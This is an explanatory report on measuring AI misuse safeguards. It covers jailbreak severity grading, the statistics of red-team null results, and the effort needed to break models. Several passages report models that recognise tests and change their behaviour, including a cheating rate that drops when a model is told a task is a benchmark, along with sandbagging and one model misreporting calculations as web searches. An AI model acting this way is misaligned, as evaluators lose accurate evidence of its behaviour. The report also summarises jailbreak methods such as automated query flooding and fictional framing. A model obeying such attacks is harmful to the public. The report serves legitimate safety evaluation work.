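Suppose users send 10,000 requests about cybersecurity, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 200 legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 98 harmful requests and 1,500 legitimate ones. The wide margin therefore stops eight more harmful requests but also blocks 1,300 more legitimate ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the eight requests could have led to and what the legitimate users were trying to protect.

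Blocks on harmless requests mostly affect programmers and defenders. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic added a stricter classifier, which it says flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so users usually still get some help.

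| Grade | What it unblocks | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to be harmful |
| Narrow harmful | A specific harmful behaviour | Usually low to moderate severity, because the attacker can do little else with it |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | The most concerning |

These grades help keep people from treating every bypass as an emergency. The number of known jailbreaks is a poor guide to which company's model is safer. A company that blocks almost nothing in cybersecurity will have few jailbreaks to report because users don't need them, while one with a wide safety margin may have dozens, nearly all of them minor.

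However, the developer decides where the margin ends, and therefore which jailbreaks count as minor. Outsiders can check that decision only if they know what the classifier is supposed to block and why. Anthropic's published examples for its four categories of cyber use help outsiders do this, although for flaw-finding, they would also have to test other models.

A jailbreak's narrowness can also be a misleading guide to its severity. A jailbreak that exposes a single flaw in software that half the world's banks use may be more dangerous than one that works on 50 trivial tasks, and three broad grades can't capture that difference.

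### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic is developing a finer scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving its strongest cyber models to selected defenders. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
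| Breadth | Works on only one flaw | Works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The first and third axes, capability gain and ease of weaponization, are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter all day but gives a professional hacker something valuable would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

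The quality of the results also affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws in a program and only two are real. If it takes an expert to tell which two, the capability gain score is lower, because the attacker still needs the judgement that the model was meant to replace.

Grading works in three steps:

1. Graders score capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, or informational.
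2. Otherwise, they score the other three axes and add up all four. The total gives a provisional level, up to CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.
3. They may raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's level. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to need its own response, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to fix. Or it may become much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

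The ban on lowering a level is sensible, because a company under pressure to keep a product online can always think of reasons why a bad score is exaggerated. But the ban doesn't remove that pressure, and graders who want a lower level can still give lower scores on the axes.

Adding the scores can also hide important differences between jailbreaks. One that gives attackers only slight help but is easy to use and widely known may get a total close to that of one that gives expert-level help but is secret and hard to run. The two call for different responses, since the company might have years to deal with the secret one, or only until someone leaks it. Publishing all four scores along with the level would let readers see the difference.

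### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events.

If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because it would have given the attacker a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew to protect. If the jailbreak worked on only this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, and the total might have looked modest. But Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, so graders could have raised this one.

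Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw in the same code. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Grading stops there, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 even if it is public and works on the first try. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the grade differs because other tools can now find the flaw.

A CJS level therefore needs a date, and graders may have to revise it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says of cyber risk in general that today's advanced capability may become an ordinary part of defence. Levels can also rise. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher has kept secret scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online.

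The Log4Shell score fell because attackers gained other ways to find the flaw and defenders gained the means to detect and fix it. Anthropic's example combines these two separate changes because they happened together. If a dozen AI models could find a new flaw but nobody had fixed it yet, a thirteenth model would add little for attackers. A jailbreak of that model would score low, even though the danger to the software's owners would still be very high.

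### Who sets the baseline, and who does the grading

The choice of baseline can determine the whole result, because a finding that scores zero for capability gain is graded no further. Someone has to choose which other models count as widely available, and whether to test them with their safeguards on or jailbroken. A company that compares its own jailbroken model with a jailbroken rival will find a smaller gain than one that leaves the rival's safeguards on.

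If every company scores jailbreaks of its own models against the latest models from other companies, the baseline moves, and the scores can stay low even as all the models become better at attacking computers. This may be the right way to decide whether to fix or withdraw one model, since attackers would switch to another, but it is a poor way to track how much help attackers can get overall. Graders could solve this by also scoring each jailbreak against a fixed set of tools, such as those available at the start of 2025.

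The draft scale doesn't require an outsider to do the grading. Researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but Anthropic reviews them. Anthropic also ran the comparison with weaker models when it assessed the Amazon report. Anthropic knows its own safeguards best and can work quickly, but it has a strong interest in a low score, especially if a high one could lead a government to restrict the model.

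*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on models from several companies and then assess how serious it is. This would give all companies the same baseline. But the agencies would need enough staff to respond within days, and they wouldn't be entirely neutral, since a government that has already acted on a jailbreak has reason to call it severe.

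Several companies and a government institute could test how much scores on the scale depend on the grader by independently scoring the same 20 jailbreaks. If their scores often differed by two levels, the scale wouldn't yet be ready to guide decisions about which models people can use.

CNAS also suggests four different axes. Three roughly cover what Anthropic's do: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth. Adding one would be valuable because a serious cyberattack takes many exchanges.

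### Grading jailbreaks in biology

Anthropic designed its scale for cybersecurity, and the scale would need substantial changes to work for biology, mainly because capability gain is harder to measure there. In cybersecurity, graders can give the same code to several models and count the flaws each one finds. In biology, they have to rely on experts' estimates of how much an answer would help, and experts may disagree.

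Ease of weaponization would also mean something different for biology. On the cyber scale, it measures the effort needed to turn a jailbreak into a working attack, and the model can do much of that work itself. Someone with a perfect jailbreak for biology still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Graders would need a way to score how much the model helps with these, or they would overrate jailbreaks that produce impressive text and underrate ones that solve a mundane laboratory problem.

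CNAS's axes transfer more easily because they refer to dangerous results in general, although they also leave open how to measure the danger. The Log4Shell rule transfers worst. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once defenders install the fix, but no update can protect people from a pathogen in that way. Instructions for making a pathogen could be just as deadly even if several AI models provided them, so graders in biology shouldn't give a jailbreak a zero merely because another model would give the same answer.

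## What a search that finds nothing can show

When testers get no harmful answers out of a model, the model may be safe, or they may have missed the attack that works. Companies often cite such null results when they release a model, but they rarely spell out the argument, which needs four premises:

1. The testers made enough attempts that a serious weakness would probably have shown up.
2. Their attempts resembled what real attackers would do.
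3. The model would also resist wordings and methods that nobody tried.
4. The model behaves the same way in tests as it does with the public.

If all four are true, the model is probably about as hard to misuse as the test suggested, but someone still has to decide whether that is safe enough. Kaur argues that null results are good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones, and that testers can calculate the difference before they start.

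### How many attempts are enough

Suppose testers send a model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public collection, and get no harmful answers. Assume for now that the requests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another, and that each has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer. The chance of getting no harmful answers from n requests is then:

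(1 − p)^n

A model that fails once in 1,000 requests passes this 520-request test 59 percent of the time (0.999^520 ≈ 0.594). A model that fails once in 10,000 requests passes 95 percent of the time. If people sent the second model a million such requests after its release, it would give about 100 harmful answers.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
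|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Testers can also turn a clean result into an upper limit on the failure rate. They look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

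p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 requests, this limit is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives nearly the same answer. Statisticians call the limit a 95 percent confidence bound. If the true rate were higher than 0.57 percent, the chance of a clean result would be less than one in twenty. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being lower, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

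A failure rate of one in 174 might be tolerable for insults, but it would be terrible for instructions to make a pathogen. Reporting "no harmful outputs in 520 attempts" makes the result sound much better than reporting the bound, though the evidence is the same. Calculating the bound takes no extra testing, so companies have little excuse for leaving it out.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

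Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift a person's beliefs by comparing an unsafe model, which fails at rate p, with a safer one, which fails at a fraction r of that rate. Kaur mostly sets r at one half, because a 50 percent cut in failures is the most common claim in safety reports.

The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − rp)^n for the safer one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

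likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio near 0 means it was strong evidence against the model being unsafe.

If 520 requests produce no observed failures, and an unsafe model would fail once in 1,000 requests, that result is 0.77 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model was unsafe should now think 44 percent. If an unsafe model would fail once in 100 requests, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person should now think about 7 percent.

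Rearranging the formula gives the number of requests needed to divide the odds by a chosen factor F, where ln is the natural logarithm:

n = ln F ÷ ln[(1 − rp) ÷ (1 − p)]

For rare failures, this is very close to ln F ÷ [p × (1 − r)], so a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many requests. The table shows Kaur's results for r = 0.5. Its last row uses the simpler formula for the chance of a clean result, without a second model for comparison.

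| Aim | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Give the unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is plenty for finding failures that happen once in 100 requests but far too few for those that happen once in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 requests as a practical limit. Even with that many, a clean result would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe if an unsafe model would fail less than about 1.4 times in 100,000.

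Nobody has measured the rates for chemical or biological misuse well enough to know whether they fall above or below that line. If they fall below it, a bigger benchmark won't solve the problem, and the company needs other evidence. It could also count borderline answers as failures, which makes failures more common and easier to measure. This only helps if models that give more borderline answers also give more dangerous ones.

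The numbers in the table depend on the choice of r. Comparing the unsafe model with one that practically never fails takes only about half as many requests. For a one-in-1,000 failure, halving the odds would then take 693 requests instead of 1,386. The choice of r still affects the numbers much less than whether the failure is common or rare.

How low the odds that a model is unsafe must be before release depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should approve the release only if those odds are 1 to 100 or lower. Suppose an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 requests and a safe one once in 2,000. If the regulator starts from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 9,204 requests without a failure. If the regulator starts from odds of nine to one that the model is unsafe, it takes about 13,600.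 Disagreements about the starting odds therefore matter less than one might expect, at least when the test is large enough to be worth running.

Under the formula, even a harmful answer can be evidence that the tested model is the safer of two possibilities. If the unsafe model fails once in 100 requests and the safer one once in 200, a single harmful answer in 520 requests favors the safer model by a factor of about seven, because the unsafe one would usually have produced about five. This is correct for failure rates, but it would be foolish to treat severe misuse this way, because a universal jailbreak is a serious finding even if it turned up only once.

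Showing that a new model is safer than the last one is harder still, because both failure rates are uncertain. Testers need about 3,679 requests for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With the 520 requests in AdvBench, they have a 23 percent chance.

### Related requests count for less

Real test collections break the assumption of independence. Their writers often start with a few templates and produce many variations of each, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of requests by the design effect:

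design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of requests in each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 requests give about as much information as 153 independent ones. With a ρ of 1, they give only as much as 21, one for each group. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends calculating the bound itself with a statistical model of the groups.

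Asking for several answers to the same request causes the same problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful requests and took five answers to each, so the 1,640 answers covered only 328 different requests. It reported that four requests had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can use this to estimate how many requests are risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

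Automated attackers tend to settle on one trick and repeat it. Ten thousand failed attempts that use the same fictional framing are good evidence that this framing doesn't work, but very little evidence about anything else.

### An expert campaign is one trial

An expert who spends two weeks trying to get a model to write ransomware uses each answer to choose the next message. The messages are therefore not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

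Treating 300 failed messages from one red-teaming campaign as independent trials would give an upper bound of 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, on the chance that a message succeeds. But messages within a campaign are not independent, so the whole campaign should count as one trial. At the same confidence level, one campaign that finds nothing shows only that another of the same kind has less than a 95 percent chance of success. Five such campaigns lower that bound to 45 percent.

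A second independent trial requires different people who know nothing about the first attempt. This conflicts with the normal advice to write up failed attempts so that the next team can skip them. Sharing notes gives the second team a better chance of finding something, but if it also finds nothing, the two results overlap and are weaker evidence than two independent ones. A company with enough money could withhold the notes from one team and share them with the rest.

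Campaigns can still provide strong evidence if the company knows how well its method works. Let q₁ be the chance that the method succeeds on an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it "succeeds" on a safe one. For a null result, the likelihood ratio is:

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, so one clean campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. About 4,400 clean benchmark requests would have the same effect if the unsafe model failed once in 1,000. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or two thirds, and a clean campaign divides the odds by only 1.5.

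| Success on unsafe model | Success on safe model | One null result divides the odds by | Five null results divide them by | Belief that the model is unsafe after one, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 59,049 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The success rates are invented for illustration. All three methods break nine out of ten unsafe models, so their attack success rates would look equally impressive. But finding nothing in five campaigns with the second method is weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in one campaign with the first, and finding nothing with the third is no evidence of safety.

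Faulty scoring can easily make a method appear to succeed on a safe model. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers flag about 30 percent of harmless answers as successes. At that rate, a method that counts as successful if any of ten attempts is flagged will succeed on a perfectly safe model about 97 percent of the time. Counting trivial bypasses, such as getting the model to scan harmless code, causes a similar problem.

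To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a model already known to be unsafe. They run the same procedure on it and record how often they succeed. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never publish the success rate, and without it, readers can't tell how much evidence a null result provides.

The right control depends on what the test is for. If testers want to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, the control can be another model known to have that skill. But if that model never refuses, it is a poor control for a test of safeguards, since anyone can get harmful answers from it. A better control would be an older version of the tested model with a jailbreak that the company knows about and the testers don't. If the testers miss that jailbreak, their failure to find anything in the new model is not very reassuring.

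Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be safe, and there may not be one. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ instead, which gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence is.

The number of weaknesses a search finds can depend heavily on its method. Wei and colleagues compared methods on gpt-oss-20b, giving each the same budget, and the totals ranged from 12 to 47. Most of these weaknesses didn't involve misuse, but the comparison illustrates why a report of finding nothing means little unless readers know who searched and how.

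A model may still be likely to have a serious jailbreak after a good campaign finds none, because one was very likely to begin with. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, although newer models took longer to jailbreak. Someone who begins 95 percent sure that a model has a serious jailbreak should still be 68 percent sure after one null result from the best method in the table.

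### Attackers don't choose requests at random

One objection to judging misuse risk by failure rates is that attackers look for a request that works, then reuse it, and may publish or sell it. If one request in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who has found it can succeed every time, even though requests sent at random would almost always fail.

This objection holds for the 0.57 percent bound, which is not a criminal's chance of success. The bound is more relevant to people who type a harmful request on impulse and give up when the model refuses.

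The objection doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, which depends only on how often a search succeeds on safe and unsafe models, however clever the testers make the search. Rates also remain useful when measured per attacker instead of per request. Suppose each skilled attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak within a month. A red team with the same skill and time would have a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. But if 50 such attackers work independently, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and if that person publishes the method, others can use it.

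The table of sample sizes may not hold, because it assumes independent requests. Under that assumption, finding a rare failure takes a very large number of requests. A search that adapts to each answer could find such failures much faster, and Kaur calls this possibility the most important open question for the calculation. The large gap between adaptive search and a fixed template in *The Attacker Moves Second* suggests that adaptation can help a great deal, at least in hijacking attacks. A null result from a strong adaptive search may therefore be much stronger evidence than the number of requests implies. Testers would need a positive control to find out how much stronger.

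### Test requests and real use

These calculations apply only to misuse that resembles the test. Suppose a model's safeguards hold for short questions but fail in nearly every long coding session. A test of 100,000 short questions will find no failures, even though the safeguards will rarely stop criminals who use the model for long coding sessions. Testers can't use a clean result to put a limit on the failure rate in real use unless they have some reason to think that real use resembles the test.

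Nobody can list every possible form of misuse, so a company can't know what share of them its search covered. But it can report which languages, tools, conversation lengths and types of attacker it tried and which it left out, so that readers can at least see the obvious gaps.

Kaur measured how far two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing their requests with 9,089 opening messages that real people sent to chatbots. One measure compared wording and the other compared meaning, with higher scores indicating greater similarity. The benchmark requests scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but about 0.06 on both measures when compared with the real messages.

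This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem. Most people don't ask chatbots for help with weapons, so a collection of harmful requests should look different from ordinary conversations. A comparison with requests from real attackers would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Kaur thinks building one is more important than enlarging the existing benchmarks. AI companies already have some of these requests from accounts they have banned for misuse. They could let outside testers compare them with the benchmarks under a confidentiality agreement, which would be safer than publishing them.

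OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the new answers for bad behaviour and estimates how common that behaviour will be after release.

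*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports results from about 1.3 million conversations. The researchers compared replaying conversations with using prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven, little better than chance. Replaying also produced some large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off calculations as web searches in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual figure was 35.2.

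This helps with common problems, but not much with severe misuse. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million of them. The main study also left out business customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and programs that use the models directly, so it would miss much of the activity that matters for cyberattacks. A separate test used coding sessions, but they came from OpenAI's own employees.

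Past conversations are also a poor guide to misuse when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. Criminals who had no use for the old model may start using the new one. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of conversations can change in this way, and says that red-teaming is still necessary for rare failures.

Outside testers who can't read private conversations can replay public ones instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this as a complement to hand-written prompts, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests. Predictions from WildChat, a public collection, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat result is surprisingly good, and independent testers could use the method to check some of a company's claims about ordinary use.

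### Wordings that nobody tried

A model can also pass a test because it has learned to refuse particular phrases. Kaur distinguishes this from learning to avoid the harm itself. Published attacks have got past refusals by rephrasing a request, translating it or giving it a fictional setting, which suggests that models often learn to refuse certain wordings without fully learning to avoid the harm.

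*SSP-Bench* (2026) tested how well refusal tests with a fixed set of requests predict a model's results on newly generated requests. The combined score from the fixed tests had a correlation of 0.73 with the new benchmark, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Individual tests did worse, and one had almost no correlation with the new results. Fixed tests can therefore give a rough idea of which models are safer, but a perfect score on one test is weak evidence that a given model will refuse requests for the same harm when they are worded differently.

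The same paper found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99 percent on safety but answered only 78 to 84 percent of the harmless requests. When testers find nothing, part of the reason may be that the model refuses whenever a topic sounds alarming, and an attacker who avoids alarming words could do much better than the testers did.

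Kaur recommends trying each request in several forms and reporting whether the answers are consistent. Testers should also keep some families of attack out of the known set and compare their success rate with that of the known attacks. If the known attacks fail and the held-out ones often work, the company has mostly taught the model to pass its own tests. If both fail, the null result is much more convincing, though someone may still invent an attack outside both groups.

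### Models that recognise tests

Many models can now tell when they are in a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of replayed conversations, and nearly all conversations from traditional tests.

Models don't always mention when they recognize a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes UK AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Testers who look for such remarks in a model's reasoning would therefore miss most cases.

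If a model is more cautious in tests, extra requests won't help, because they only show more about how it behaves in tests. A positive control can also mislead. If the new model recognises the test and the control model doesn't, the testers will overestimate how well their method works on the new model.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Most of the evidence on this comes from alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves of its own accord. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives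 little idea of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

Small experiments have found quite different effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

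Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied responded worse to warnings and restrictions during long tasks in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. A model that recognises a test may therefore misjudge what the testers want.

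There is less evidence about misuse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models that anyone can download on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests, but with only 13.2 percent when the researchers added that a grader would assess the answer. A company that saw only the second figure would underestimate compliance with the plain requests by about a quarter.

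However, telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance even more, to 12.2 percent. Any wording that suggested the answer mattered may simply have lowered compliance. The averages also hide large differences, since calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant effect. Most of the models were small, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

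*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed the models' internal activity directly to make them more or less aware of being tested. In some examples, increasing this awareness made a model carry out a harmful task it had refused before. In others, reducing it had the same effect. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming every model behaves better when it is more aware of being tested.

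The problem is probably less serious for tests of safeguards against misuse than for alignment tests. A criminal can also claim that a request is only a test, so if that claim makes a model more helpful, the testers have found a jailbreak. Testers can also send their attacks through an ordinary account and write them as a real attacker would, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Tests of skill are harder to disguise because practice networks often look artificial, so sandbagging is a bigger concern in those tests.

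To check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, testers can run the same attacks with and without obvious signs of a test. If the results differ, they should report both and base their risk estimate on the worse one. If the results don't differ, the null result is somewhat more trustworthy, but only for the signs the testers thought to remove.

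## How much effort it takes to break current safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Testers therefore learn more by measuring how much time, skill and money a jailbreak takes than by asking whether one is possible. Testing laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes an expert with tools needs to open one. A great many people could manage a jailbreak that takes an expert ten minutes. If it takes an expert team several weeks, most criminals will give up, and the company has longer to notice the attempts and ban the accounts.

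### What an effort figure depends on

UK AISI's red team can achieve far more in an hour than a beginner can. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it answered. The institute pays staff outside its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, so seven hours of an expert's time costs less than £600. This figure excludes the time the team spent building its tools, which a new attacker would have to build, buy or steal.

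The effort required also depends on access. OpenAI switched off some protections for the institute and shared prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. A criminal would have none of this access and would risk a ban with every attempt.

The figure also depends on what counts as a break and when the testers give up. Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a cap on its use. A team that finds nothing in two days can report only that a break would take it more than two days. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to compare such safeguards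 across models.

If a team breaks a model in six hours, it shows that attackers with the same skills, tools and access can do it in that time. The figure is an upper bound on the effort such attackers need, since another team might start with a better idea and finish in one hour. Less skilled attackers could take much longer, but they would need almost no time if someone gave them the finished jailbreak.

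How long a jailbreak keeps working matters as much as how long it takes to find. Six hours of work is more worthwhile for an attacker if the jailbreak lasts three months than if the company fixes it the next day. None of the timings below come with a figure for how long the jailbreak kept working.

### From minutes to hours

The institute's best-known result compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. In both tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Finding one for the first model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked on 98 percent of the requests. Finding one for the second took more than seven hours and required a new, complex attack, which worked on 89 percent. The institute made three other comparisons of this kind.

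| What differs | Faster break | Slower break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Company | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
| How people get the model | 20 minutes (downloadable) | 5 hours (run by the company) | 15 |

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". The 40-fold difference is rough because it compares one attack on one model with one attack on another. If the expert had needed 20 minutes to remember the public attack, the ratio would have been about 20. The institute doesn't name the models, so they may come from different companies. Differences between companies alone can produce a tenfold gap, and they may explain some of the apparent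 progress over six months.

Comparing types of request is more convincing because the model is the same. Companies had built extra classifiers for biological misuse and left other areas with weaker defences. Biology also has fewer legitimate requests that look dangerous, so a company can block more dangerous-looking requests without annoying many users.

In May 2026, The New York Times reported that getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot took roughly six hours, almost certainly referring to the GPT-5.5 test described earlier. This is a large improvement on the 10 minutes that a non-biological jailbreak took on the model in the table. The seven hours from 2025 were for biology, so the similar times don't show that progress stopped. The comparison with the 10-minute jailbreak is loose, since the institute didn't say which non-biological requests it used, but it fits with companies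 having extended their stronger safeguards to cybersecurity.

Results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, were similar. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, writes that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in the same model family. Defence will usually take far more effort than attack, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and the company has to find as many as it can.

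Hours spent breaking safeguards are not fully comparable across years. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If a 2026 team with better tools takes as long as a 2025 team did, the newer safeguards are probably stronger.

Human hours are also becoming less relevant as a measure of how hard safeguards are to break. Anthropic's 2025 paper on its early classifiers had "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its title, which was then a reasonable sign of strength. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and Anthropic's Anvil now also gets past cyber safeguards within hours. Effort figures should therefore state the computing cost as well as the human time.

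### Smarter models are not much harder to break

A model's capability was a weak predictor of how well it resisted attacks in an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute used attacks from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

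The contest measured how often attacks succeeded, not how long they took to develop, and it tested AI agents. But OpenAI's results are similar. Without its classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, although it is more capable. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much a company invests in its defences.

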